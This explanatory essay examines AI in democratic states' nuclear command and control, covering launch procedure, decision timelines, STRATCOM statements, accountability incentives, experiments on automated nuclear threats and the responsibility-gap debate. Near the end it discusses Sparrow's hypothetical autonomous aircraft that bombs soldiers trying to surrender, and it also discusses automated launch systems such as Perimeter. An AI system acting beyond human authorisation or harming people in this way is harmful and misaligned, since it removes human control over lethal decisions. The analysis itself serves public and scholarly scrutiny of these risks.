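# Accountability and Ethical Constraints on AI in Nuclear Decision-Making in Democratic States

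## How is a nuclear launch decided, and where could AI enter?

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures a state uses to monitor its nuclear weapons and to order or withhold their use. Computers have been part of it since the Cold War. Armed forces are now bringing artificial intelligence into most of what they do, and could extend it to NC3. Democracies have a particular stake in how far this goes because the person who orders a launch there is elected and must answer to voters, a legislature and courts, while software cannot be held to account through elections or trials.

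AI could inform a launch decision by sorting the data that reach a president, make the decision by launching without anyone's consent, or carry it out by relaying or executing a person's order. Public debate often conflates these roles. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, finds no serious proposal to hand the launch decision to a computer, and places nearly all the applications worth debating between that extreme and harmless office software.

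The American procedure is the best documented. (In Britain the decision belongs to the prime minister, in France to the president.)

### One person's decision

Only the US President may order the use of nuclear weapons, and the President needs no one else's consent, an arrangement called sole authority. It grew largely out of policy. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it to a 1948 National Security Council paper that left the decision to the President. Its usual legal basis is the President's constitutional role as Commander in Chief. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

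The designers of sole authority meant it partly as a control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* counts it among the measures that stop a rogue commander, or a mistake in a silo or submarine, from starting a war. The designers also wanted speed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* traces the whole fast, one-person procedure to the Cold War fear of sudden Soviet attack. In polling that Knight-Boyle cites, 61% of Americans were somewhat or very uneasy about sole authority.

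Officers must carry out legal orders and refuse illegal ones. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead more often to consultation and an amended order than to refusal.

The political scientist Peter Feaver separates cases where the military wakes up the President from cases where the President wakes up the military. The argument for AI that saves minutes comes from the first case, in which missiles are already in the air. In the second, no missiles are on their way and there is time to ask questions, so such AI has little to offer. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM, which is responsible for nuclear operations), told Knight-Boyle that in that situation he would begin by asking his own operations centre why the President was calling about nuclear weapons at all.

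### From detection to launch

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket almost as soon as it ignites. Ground stations process the signal and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, STRATCOM in Nebraska and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Machine learning could help here because it is good at picking faint patterns out of noisy data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists merging sensor data on a possible air attack as a plausible application. The volume of data will probably grow. In *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, Correll, the 2025 nominee to lead STRATCOM, supported adding "non-traditional" sensors to the warning network. According to the senators' question to him, US Space Command runs the sensors and the system that fuses their data, while STRATCOM remains responsible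 for the integrity of the warning. An AI tool for fusing data would therefore involve both commands' responsibilities.

Warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM then give their commanders a first judgement of how confident they are that the attack is real. The main safeguard at this stage is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect heat, while five ground radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, detect the missiles themselves at ranges of up to about 3,000 miles. Something that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor will probably not cause one in a radar at the same moment, so agreement between the two is much better evidence than a strong signal from either alone.

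AI could speed up this attack assessment by resolving conflicts between the two streams, but it could also weaken the safeguard. If one model combines both streams into a single verdict, whoever receives that verdict has one check instead of two independent ones. Comparing the streams also doesn't help when false data enter downstream of the sensors. The essay's example is a realistic training tape loaded by accident into a live warning computer, as happened in 1979. The tape showed just what an attack would look like, so a model working only from sensor data would almost certainly have classified it as genuine, and someone had to look outside the data to find the error.

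Data processing cannot remove all uncertainty. Warning sensors cannot show whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and hypersonic glide vehicles can change course in flight, which makes their targets hard to predict.

If the warning holds up, increasingly senior officials join an emergency conference, and eventually the President. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably bring the President in at once. Advisers describe the situation, though some may be unreachable. Once the President wants to discuss strike options, the call becomes a formal nuclear decision conference, run by the Pentagon command centre. Software could give participants summaries, maps and estimates of what the enemy intends. This is decision support, meaning software that filters, estimates or recommends but leaves the choice to a person. An error would have the greatest effect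 here, because the President has almost no independent way to check what the screen shows.

The options come from a "black book" that a military aide carries near the President at all times, inside the briefcase called the football. Planners at STRATCOM prepare these options years ahead from presidential guidance. They choose targets, match weapons to them, and keep revising the plans as, for instance, Russia builds or dismantles silos. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict. The President may also decline to respond, or ask for something that is not in the book. STRATCOM can then plan a small new strike fairly quickly, but a large one would take longer than a crisis allows, partly because lawyers and planners in three different offices still review it.

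AI is well suited to planning. It could update target lists, work out flight paths for cruise missiles or compare courses of action, and the essay mentions the last two. The risk is modest in peacetime, when people have months to check the output, but greater during an attack. Faster software would shorten the time needed to draft a new option but not the time a lawyer needs to read it, so the pressure to cut the lawyer's time would grow.

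To give the order, the President reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code only proves the President's identity. The command centre then converts the order into an encrypted message, reportedly about 150 characters long, and broadcasts it. AI has little to add to authentication, which is a simple check that the code matches. It might help route the message by finding a surviving path through damaged satellites, radio links and airborne command posts. AI would then be helping to carry out a decision, and should be judged on whether the message received matches the President's order.

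Crews then open their safes and compare the codes. In a squadron of 50 land-based missiles, five crews of two officers each turn keys to "vote" for launch. Two crews' votes are enough, so the missiles would still launch if the other six officers refused. A submarine launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain. Nobody can recall a missile after it leaves. Engineers could technically automate the crews' part, but doing so would remove the last people who could notice that something was wrong. A far less contentious use of AI is predictive maintenance software, which could flag parts shortly before they fail. This is attractive because, according to Correll, the present forces are operating well beyond their intended service lives.

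### The minutes available

A long-range missile launched from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service, and one launched from a submarine close to American shores might take half that. Most of the timings below come from Knight-Boyle, who takes several of them from a 2019 reconstruction by the nuclear-command specialist Bruce Blair.

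| Stage | Missile from Russian territory (about 30 minutes) | Missile from a nearby submarine (about 15 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | Almost at once | Almost at once |
| President can first hear of it | Within minutes | Within minutes |
| Radars confirm | About 10 minutes after launch | Depends on the launch point |
| President considers and decides | Less than 10 minutes | Less again |
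| Command centre sends the order | About 1 minute | About 1 minute |
| US land-based missiles fire | From about 2 minutes after the order arrives | From about 2 minutes after the order arrives |
| Latest moment for an order, if those missiles are to leave before impact (arithmetic) | About minute 27 | About minute 12 |

The last row is a best case, because it assumes that every step goes perfectly. In the submarine case, detection, assessment, briefing and decision must all fit into about twelve minutes. The literature often gives the President less than ten minutes to decide, but that figure deserves some caution. Knight-Boyle takes it from the Congressional Research Service, which credits it to "some analysts", so the two sources provide only one estimate. In his memoirs, Ronald Reagan put the time at six minutes.

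The deadline comes from an option called launch under attack, which means firing American missiles after warning of an attack but before most of the incoming warheads explode. Missiles in silos sit at known locations, so a president who waits may lose them. Submarines at sea can fire later because an enemy would struggle to find them. It therefore hardly matters that the submarines' missiles need about 15 minutes to be ready after an order, roughly the flight time of a missile from a nearby enemy submarine.

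The shortage of time depends partly on which weapons a country keeps and how it plans to use them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that a country without vulnerable silos would have less to fear from a false warning, whether a person or a machine produced it. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina have argued that current policy pushes a president towards launching under attack. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, defenders of prompt launch reply that it is only an option, that the President may always wait, and that no sensible president would read an ambiguous signal as an all-out attack. Correll opposed lowering the alert level of the land-based missiles. As long as that view prevails, the time pressure will remain, and so will the demand for software that promises to save a minute or two.

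### Different software, different failures

"AI" covers several technologies in this debate, and they go wrong in different ways.

In fixed-rule automation, programmers write out each instruction. Much of nuclear command already relies on it, including the launch computer into which a crew enters the number of a strike plan. Such a program fails when it follows its instructions in circumstances the programmers did not foresee, or on data it should never have been given. The damage can be enormous, but investigators can trace how the input led to the output and correct the rule.

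Machine learning has no such list of rules. Developers show a system many examples, and it adjusts a vast number of internal values until its outputs fit them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* explains that people can inspect these values but in general cannot translate them into reasons. The system learns correlations, so it may misclassify an unfamiliar event even when no line of code is faulty. Early warning is hard for this technique because nobody has a collection of real nuclear missile attacks to train on. Developers would have to rely on tests and simulations, and a real attack, the event that matters most, would be the one least like the training data. The essay adds that people can recognise a bad output only if they have some truth to test it against. During an attack, they would not have that truth until the warheads arrived.

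Language models, which power chatbots, are machine-learning systems that produce text. They inherit the slants and gaps of the text they are trained on, and they can state falsehoods as confidently as facts. When a sensor classifier fails, it raises a false alarm or misses a real threat. A language model might instead give the decision conference a clear but unfounded paragraph about an adversary's intentions, which is harder to spot as an error because it looks like staff work.

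These differences affect blame as well as safety. If a program followed its rule, investigators can look to whoever wrote or approved that rule. Many more people could be responsible for a model's inference, and it is harder to say who they are.

### What Strategic Command has confirmed

STRATCOM's leaders have firmly ruled out some uses of AI but given little detail about how they use it. In August 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then the commander, told reporters that AI could help people analyse large amounts of intelligence and surveillance data. The Washington Times (2024) also reported that American forces prohibit using AI to authorise nuclear operations. In November, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *STRATCOM Boss*, Cotton told an audience that his headquarters did not have, and never would have, an equivalent of the WOPR, the computer that controls the American arsenal in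 the 1983 film *WarGames*.

The fullest statement came from Cotton (2024), who said in his *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address* that STRATCOM was developing AI-enabled, "human-led" decision-support tools to help leaders respond to complex situations under time pressure. This confirms that the tools are in development but not that any are in use, and Cotton did not say at which stage of a launch decision they would be used. He also called for research into cascading effects between AI models, unexpected behaviour and the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions, and conceded that his command still struggled to access its own data. 404 Media's *Why the US General in Charge of Nuclear Weapons Said He Needs AI* complained of buzzwords and, fairly, of a lack of specifics.

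Two published versions of a passage in Cotton's speech give it different meanings. In STRATCOM's transcript, Cotton says that "we must always maintain a human decision in the loop", then begins a new sentence about maximising the adoption of AI by becoming a data-centric organisation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* joins the two sentences, so that the human stays in the loop *in order to* maximise adoption. This turns a constraint on AI into a means of getting more of it. Cotton was speaking aloud and other people added the punctuation, but the transcript's version fits the rest of the speech better.

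Correll took command in December 2025, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* presents him as continuing Cotton's push. In March 2026, he told a House subcommittee that AI was among the technologies changing the character of war (The Washington Times, 2026). He made his most specific remarks as commander at a later edition of the conference that Cotton had addressed, as reported in GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. He said that AI could flag signs of change well before a human analyst and supply decision-support and wargaming tools that quickly model missions, but that it would not replace people in key decisions. He thought that the first country to harness it fully and responsibly would gain a "possibly existential advantage", and that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology to use.

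There is firm evidence that STRATCOM has been developing decision-support tools and that its commanders rule out AI that makes the launch decision. Better warning, faster analysis, wargaming and extra sensors remain uses of AI that commanders have said they want or think possible. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* states that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command and control.

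The groundwork for AI is more visible. STRATCOM is moving NC3 from its old equipment to modern information technology, and Cotton spoke of secure cloud computing for critical applications. These changes would give AI the connected, readable data it needs. Knight-Boyle points out that they will also make NC3 more exposed to cyberattack, since the older systems were largely safe because they were not connected to the internet.

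### In, on and out of the loop

When officials promise to keep a human "in the loop", they borrow a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* sets out the standard distinctions. A human is in the loop when the system cannot take a given action until a person authorises it, and on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

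A US launch today involves people at several points: the warning teams, the President, the command centre and the crews. Requiring a "human in the loop" does not settle how many of them must stay, or whether the loop includes the assessment of warning data or only the final order. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a hypothetical chain with no people between the satellites and a confident recommendation to the President. There is still a human in the loop because the President decides, but everything the President knows has come from the machine. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when there is reason to doubt it, makes the President less likely to challenge the recommendation. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* identifies a similar neglected danger, that AI used throughout the system may create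 false confidence in the information that reaches leaders, whoever signs the order.

### What it means to be accountable

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. A person can be in the loop, meaning that they have a role in the procedure, without being able to give that explanation. For example, a launch officer who turns a key on a valid order can hardly account for the quality of the warning that led to the order.

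In a democracy, accountability takes several forms, which apply to different people. The President is politically accountable to voters and to Congress, which can demand testimony, withhold money or impeach. Legal accountability is to the courts, under domestic law and the law of armed conflict. Military accountability is to the chain of command, through inspection, dismissal and court martial, and it covers the crews and warning teams whom voters never see. Public accountability is looser. People must justify themselves to the press, outside experts and citizens, who can damage reputations but cannot impose a sentence, and whose scrutiny depends heavily on how much the government has disclosed.

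Accountability mechanisms cannot operate within a ten-minute decision window. They work beforehand, when people write and review war plans and approve equipment, or afterwards, if the institutions needed to hold an inquiry survive. AI moves more of the decision to the earlier stage, because the choice of training data or of an alarm threshold may shape what a president sees years later. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* identifies the people currently involved as the designers who build the system, the commanders who authorise its use and the operators who monitor it. The president, who would bear the political responsibility for a launch, may never have met any of them.

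## Why would answering to voters, legislatures and courts make a state more cautious?

Leaders who expect to be held accountable for an AI system's mistakes have a reason to avoid using it that other rulers lack. The argument that democracies will be more cautious rests on this incentive, so it assumes only that elected leaders are easier to punish than dictators, even if they are no wiser.

### The leader's calculation

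Suppose a leader is deciding whether to give some task in NC3 to a machine. Let G stand for the military gain, such as minutes saved or a better chance of retaliating after an enemy has destroyed the capital. Let p be the probability that the machine makes a serious error, M the military and human cost of that error, and P the political cost to the leader. A leader who weighs only these things will automate if

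G > p × (M + P)

Accountability mainly raises P, the political damage a leader would suffer from an error. Suppose, for illustration, that using a machine for a task brings a gain of 10 but carries a 1% chance of an error that does 800 in damage. Without political damage, the expected loss is 8, which is less than the gain, so the machine looks worth using. If the error would also do the leader 400 in political damage, the expected loss rises to 12, and the leader will leave the task to people.

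Accountability may also reduce p, because officials who expect hard questions have a reason to test a system thoroughly. But a lower p makes automation more attractive, so scrutiny could lead states to build safer systems without building fewer.

The political penalty (P) also matters less as the damage (M) grows. If the error would start an all-out nuclear war, M is so large that P hardly matters. Dictators also fear dying in such a war, and a democracy may have no voters left to remove its leaders. P matters more for errors the country would survive, such as an alert raised on a false warning or the loss of a nuclear-armed drone.

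### Blame, exposure and lawful orders

The most direct reason for caution is fear of blame. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes experiments in which people trusted human forecasters over an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better, and lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in the humans after a mistake. If voters react the same way, they will blame a president more for a machine's false alarm than for an officer's. They may well not, because losing confidence in a tool is different from wanting to punish whoever bought it.

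There is better evidence that politicians anticipate public anger in general. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite experiments on members of the Israeli parliament, who were more willing to use force when the public favoured it because they feared the political consequences of defying opinion. These experiments do not establish that voters would react badly to automation.

If a hearing or newspaper report exposes an automated launch system, the leader who approved it may suffer politically years before the system fails, or even if it never does. This matters because that leader may well have left office by the time it fails.

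In this argument, courts matter mainly because of their effect on officers. Officers must refuse illegal orders, so they have good reason to want to know who gave them. If the president gives an order, an officer can question the president at the time and an inquiry can do so later, but with an automated order there would be no such person to question.

The evidence that officers think this way is thin. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then head of US Air Force Global Strike Command, said the Air Force planned to put a crew in its new B-21 bomber. "I like the man in the loop", he explained, particularly for nuclear missions. Horowitz and colleagues quote this as a sign of generals' discomfort with uncrewed nuclear aircraft, but Rand did not mention law or responsibility. They also describe a survey in which soldiers who direct air strikes from the ground tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones.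 The soldiers thought a pilot with "skin in the game" would perform better, though there was no evidence that pilots did. Other military personnel dispute the finding, which at most suggests that soldiers value a colleague with something to lose.

Professional caution also exists outside democracies. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, correctly reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a malfunction.

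### Trusting officers or trusting machines

Nuclear forces should always fire when the leader validly orders it and never fire otherwise. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3*, credits Peter Feaver with naming this the always/never problem. No arrangement fully meets both requirements, so states favor one over the other.

Under assertive control, the leader keeps the ability to launch at the centre. If the leader dies or communications fail, the weapons stay unusable, which engineers call failing safe. Under delegative control, the officers who hold the weapons can use them even after losing contact with the leader, so the force can "fail deadly". Feaver's *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations*, an article from the early 1990s, offered a deductive framework for predicting which systems new nuclear states would build, because reliable data on them were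 scarce.

The distinction helps explain who might want automation. Rulers who distrust their officers will favour assertive control, but then an enemy who kills the ruler, in what strategists call a decapitation strike, may disable the whole arsenal. Giving the weapons to colonels removes that danger, but the colonels may be disloyal. A machine seems to solve both problems, because it can outlast the ruler and cannot join a coup. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a government might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could keep control, and that this could especially appeal to a regime afraid of its own military elite. Elected leaders who trust their officers can delegate to them instead.

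The American record fits this reasoning. Narang judges that no other nuclear power seems to have delegated the ability to use its weapons as far as the United States "did and does". For much of the early Cold War, bomber crews on airborne alert could physically deliver their bombs. American submarine crews could have launched after losing contact with their government, as British crews still can. Being able to launch did not give crews the legal authority to do so, and these arrangements depended on trusting them to obey the rules when nobody could stop them.

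Trust in officers should therefore reduce the demand for automation, but it does not necessarily reduce the danger of nuclear war. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis makes their use more likely, even if neither side formally crosses a red line. A democracy could be cautious about automation and still take considerable risks by giving its commanders this authority.

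Narang also thinks the two categories are too rigid, because every state delegates at some point and it is more useful to ask when. A state may keep tight control of its weapons in peacetime but hand over the ability to use them once fighting starts, because it doubts that its communications will survive. Such a state might look assertive for decades and then have to decide within days whether to trust its officers or a machine.

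Horowitz and colleagues expect states to take risks with automation mainly when they fear losing their second-strike capability, meaning the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, and they treat loyalty as a lesser motive. Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand", is an example. Its sensors were to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and if the General Staff then sent no order to halt, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker. According to former Soviet officers, the system was meant to relieve Soviet leaders of the pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it entered service, but in the version that Horowitz and colleagues describe, the final step still depended on a few trusted people.

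A state's fear for its retaliatory forces affects how much it gains from automating launch, and that fear has no necessary connection with elections. A state whose missile submarines are hard to find gains little from an automatic launch system, whoever governs it, while a democracy with vulnerable forces could be tempted to build one. In 2019 the American writers Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that faster and stealthier weapons might oblige the United States to develop an automated strategic response system based on AI. Before attributing American restraint to accountability, one has to rule out the simpler explanation that American forces are comparatively safe. Horowitz and colleagues were also writing mostly about rule-based automation, so their argument applies better to launch procedures than to language models that summarise intelligence.

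Civilian control of the armed forces may also be weaker in democracies than is often assumed. *Democratically consolidated, externally threatened, and NATO aligned* (Pion-Berlin, Acácio and Ivey, 2019) examined the civilian staff of the defence ministries in Israel, India, Taiwan, Spain and Poland. Scholars had presumed that such countries would have strong civilian control, but the study found unexpected deficiencies. Two of the five, Israel and India, have nuclear weapons. Officers can be loyal without being well supervised, and a leader who relies on their loyalty may ask few questions about the equipment the military buys.

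### How accountability can encourage risk

A leader may try to blame the machine, much as politicians can already blame generals. *Principals with Agency* (2022), an article on civilian deference to the military, distinguishes deference that comes from ignorance or weakness from deference that politicians choose because it benefits them or avoids harm. By analogy, a president might defend a disastrous alert by pointing out that certified software had recommended it. In the invented example above, a leader who could shed half of the political loss would face an expected loss of 10, equal to the gain. But voters might not accept the excuse. Unlike a general, a program cannot resign or face a committee, so the blame may return to whoever chose it.

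Secrecy also lowers the political cost a leader expects from an error. If the public has only an even chance of learning about the error, a calculating leader will count only half of that cost. France was a democracy throughout its nuclear testing in Polynesia, yet The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* describes secrecy there as having "facilitated the radiological poisoning of thousands of civilians". Elections did not protect people from a programme whose effects the government could hide, and a fault in classified warning software would be easier to hide than fallout.

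Voters may also like speed and technical superiority, which would add a political reward to G. American commanders already say that the first country to harness AI fully could gain a decisive advantage, and a candidate could easily repeat this to voters. A frightened public also seems to want more defence. In one of Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, explicit Russian nuclear threats made British respondents more willing to increase military spending significantly. This doesn't show that they support automation, but a government could present automation as a way to meet the demand for more defence.

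Voters can also punish restraint. Political scientists use the term audience costs for the domestic political penalty leaders face when they make a public threat and then back down. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, a survey experiment by Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf found that Americans punish leaders who fail to carry out an explicit nuclear threat, but not those who back down from a vague one. An elected leader who has made an explicit threat therefore has less need of a machine to make it believable, but the reason is pressure from voters to follow through rather than caution.

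These pressures make accountability most effective where the public can easily see who is at fault. The public would easily understand a decision to let a computer launch missiles, and leaders would struggle to defend it. When a classifier changes the confidence attached to a warning, or a model drafts a paragraph for the President, many people could share the blame and journalists would have little to show the public. One would therefore expect elected leaders to rule out machine launch emphatically and to accept AI in warning and analysis with much less fuss. Strategic Command's public position fits this pattern, although commanders could have reached it on military grounds alone.

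### What a government might gain from an automated threat

Automation might also help a state win a confrontation without firing. The other side may not believe a leader who threatens to attack another nuclear power, because carrying out the threat would be close to suicide. The threat could become more believable if a computer will launch regardless. This is usually compared to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and one throws the steering wheel out of the window.

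Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea on the British public and on Members of Parliament. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the baseline version, Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but does not mention nuclear weapons. In the explicit versions, he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses them. They varied whether Putin would control the launch himself or an AI system would launch automatically on detecting NATO's action. They then asked participants how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon, whether Britain should defy the warning, and how likely a nuclear accident was.

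The first study, in September 2023, had 800 participants. Everyone read the baseline and then one of the two explicit versions. The second, in February 2024, repeated this with about 1,060 people but removed the sentences stating outright that Putin or a computer would make the final decision, which made the two versions more alike and the test harder. In October 2024, 117 MPs read the baseline and then both explicit versions in random order.

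Explicit threats worked better than vague ones in all three studies. In the first, 35% of respondents thought Russian nuclear use more likely than not after the vague threat, against 56% after an explicit one. Support for crossing the red line fell from 54% to 45%. The comparison between an automated threat and one under Putin's control gave more mixed results:

| Effect of automating an explicit threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
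|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO crosses the line | Yes, by about 12 points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Respondents are less willing to cross the line | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| An accidental launch seems more likely | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

The MPs were more willing to back down when a computer was in charge, even though they put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both explicit versions. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for the machine, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. Or MPs may have thought that they could more easily justify a retreat to voters by pointing to an unprecedented automated system. The second suggestion describes a form of blame-shifting, but it is a conjecture, and participants in the studies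 were not asked whom they would blame for a machine's error.

Answers to the accident question cast some doubt on the idea that legislatures will restrain automation. Members of the public thought a machine more likely to launch by mistake, but MPs, who would have to scrutinise any such system in Britain, saw no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have had more faith in the testing a country would do beforehand. The MPs were judging a Russian system, and might be more suspicious of one they had to approve and explain to constituents. Still, legislators who see no extra risk have little reason to hold hearings about it.

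These results suggest that G can be larger than military planners alone would estimate, at least for a government prepared to make aggressive nuclear threats, but they probably overstate it. The researchers told participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. Real governments would struggle to prove this because, as Horowitz and colleagues point out, automation resides in software, so a leader might give up control without being able to show an adversary that they had done so. The studies also measured only the reaction of the threatened country. They did not test how voters would react to a democratic leader who entrusted the public's survival to a computer, and the accountability argument depends on that reaction. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that their findings do not mean states should adopt such systems.

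### Does nuclear command escape democratic control anyway?

A more basic objection is that voters, legislatures and courts have never had much control over nuclear weapons, so there is little accountability to make a state cautious. Robert Dahl, the American theorist of democracy, had raised this objection by 1953. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes him as writing that democratic processes "do not operate effectively" in atomic energy policy, which he called hardly debatable.

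In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) contrasted democracy with guardianship, the belief that only a small minority is qualified to govern. Foreign Policy in Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* summarises his objection that leaving nuclear decisions to leaders and officials conflicts with political equality. Dahl argued that guardians would need the moral knowledge to understand how to achieve the public good, as well as "virtue", the ability and will to pursue it. Expertise in missiles or radar supplies neither. By this standard, an AI system is a worse candidate than a general, since it could offer at most technical skill and citizens could not remove it for lacking moral knowledge or virtue.

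Elaine Scarry presses the objection harder in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that the US Constitution requires both Congress and the citizenry to test a decision to go to war, and that a country whose leader can launch nuclear weapons alone is a monarchy in this respect. Her case centres on the consent that conventional war requires from many people, including the legislators who vote for it and the soldiers who fight it. In remarks quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Scarry thoughts* (2014), she compares nuclear weapons to torture because the people injured have consented to nothing. In Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014), she calls them "out of ratio" because a tiny number of people can injure an enormous number.

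If Scarry is right, automating the launch would remove the last few people whose agreement a nuclear war still requires. But keeping those people would not satisfy her, because she thinks a president who decides alone, even without AI, has already bypassed the consent that matters. On her view, a promise of human control protects the president's role more than the public's.

Her critics think she neglects how politics works in practice. *Bomb Control*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, complains that she overlooks the long struggle over these weapons in and around the US government, including arms-control efforts that go back to a 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear materials. *Absolute power*, a review in Business Standard, finds her argument about consent "highly abstract" and adds that Congress gave up most of its war-making power long ago. That second criticism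 suggests the problem extends beyond nuclear weapons. Congress has let presidents start conventional wars, and it may be no more willing to confront them over software.

The political scientist Bruce Russett is more hopeful. According to Warnke's review of his book *Controlling the Sword*, Russett concludes that public opinion influences security policy and that the public knows enough to deal with the key questions. He also accepts that leaders sometimes shape policy to get the popular reaction they want. His conclusion is a fair reply to the claim that nuclear matters are beyond citizens, but it has less force where the government classifies the information citizens would need.

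Some of the democratic deficit may also come from choices that a state could change. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, Sterre van Buuren separates limits inherent in nuclear weapons from limits that follow from assumptions about strategy. She thinks excessive executive power and secrecy are avoidable, but still concludes that no account of what strategy requires makes nuclear weapons sufficiently compatible with democracy. *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that even a president with sole authority may make concessions to military expertise, so formal civilian control can be weaker in practice than it looks.

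Dahl and Scarry are persuasive about the moment of launch, but automation takes years and requires money, contracts, tests and rules. During that time, legislators can refuse the money and citizens can object, provided someone tells them what the government is buying.

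## Who is responsible if AI contributes to a wrongful nuclear decision?

Voters and legislators can restrain a leader only if they can work out whom to blame. Some philosophers think that when software has helped shape a decision, there may be nobody whom it is fair to blame. They use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where an autonomous system has caused harm and it would be unjust to hold any particular person responsible.

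### The argument for a gap

The philosophical debate goes back to Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). The argument runs as follows:

1. People deserve blame for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and anyone who operates it within those limits accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns a house down, the person who lit it is to blame. If it explodes, the maker is.
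3. Learning machines upset this arrangement. Their behaviour depends on experience as well as on the original program, nobody can read off what a neural network has learnt, and some errors are a normal part of learning. Neither the maker nor the operator can predict a particular mistake.
4. For a growing class of machines, therefore, nobody has enough control to deserve the blame.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face the gap.

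One of Matthias's examples resembles missile warning. A program looks for cancer cells in lung biopsies from places without a senior pathologist. Its designers have made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this means it raises more false alarms. Matthias thinks nobody could justly blame them for a false alarm if they had made the program's limits clear. A missile warning system also needs an alarm threshold, but it is much harder to decide which error is worse. A healthy patient can have a second test, while a president who is wrongly told of an attack may start a nuclear war. Whoever sets the threshold has made a judgement about that risk and ought to be able to defend it, even if they could not have foreseen the particular false alarm.

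His argument is weaker in NC3 for two other reasons. Matthias worries most about machines that keep learning while in use, but armed forces could freeze a warning model before installing it, which would make it more predictable, though no easier to interpret. Nuclear states could also realistically do without machine learning, since they ran warning networks for decades before its modern form existed. A government that adds it has therefore made a choice and can be held responsible for that choice.

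Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the problem to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, even though its sensors and orders are not at fault. His main premise is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people when nobody will accept responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who decided they should die, and why.

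Sparrow then considers who could fairly be held responsible. If the programmers warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong target, the buyer took on the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, blaming the programmers for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Blaming the commanding officer becomes less fair the more the weapon chooses its own targets, which an artillery shell cannot do, even though the officer accepted a risk in both cases that the wrong target would be hit. Punishing the machine would make sense, Sparrow thinks, only if it could suffer. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too young to deserve punishment. He concludes that using a weapon is unethical if nobody can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

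Sparrow thinks requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid this problem for a time, although competition between armed forces would push them to drop the requirement. He adds, more importantly for nuclear command, that a version of the problem arises even when a person makes the final decision, if that person relies on an AI system for the facts. His example is a fighter pilot whose display labels other aircraft as friends or foes. A president reading a computer's summary of warning data is in much the same position.

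But a warning model that mistakes sunlight for a missile plume has made an error rather than a choice. The error is more like a stray shell than a decision to kill prisoners, and Sparrow accepts that officers are responsible for stray shells. The people who put a fallible warning system into service can therefore be held responsible for its mistakes, although his pilot example shows that they may not be the people who act on the warning.

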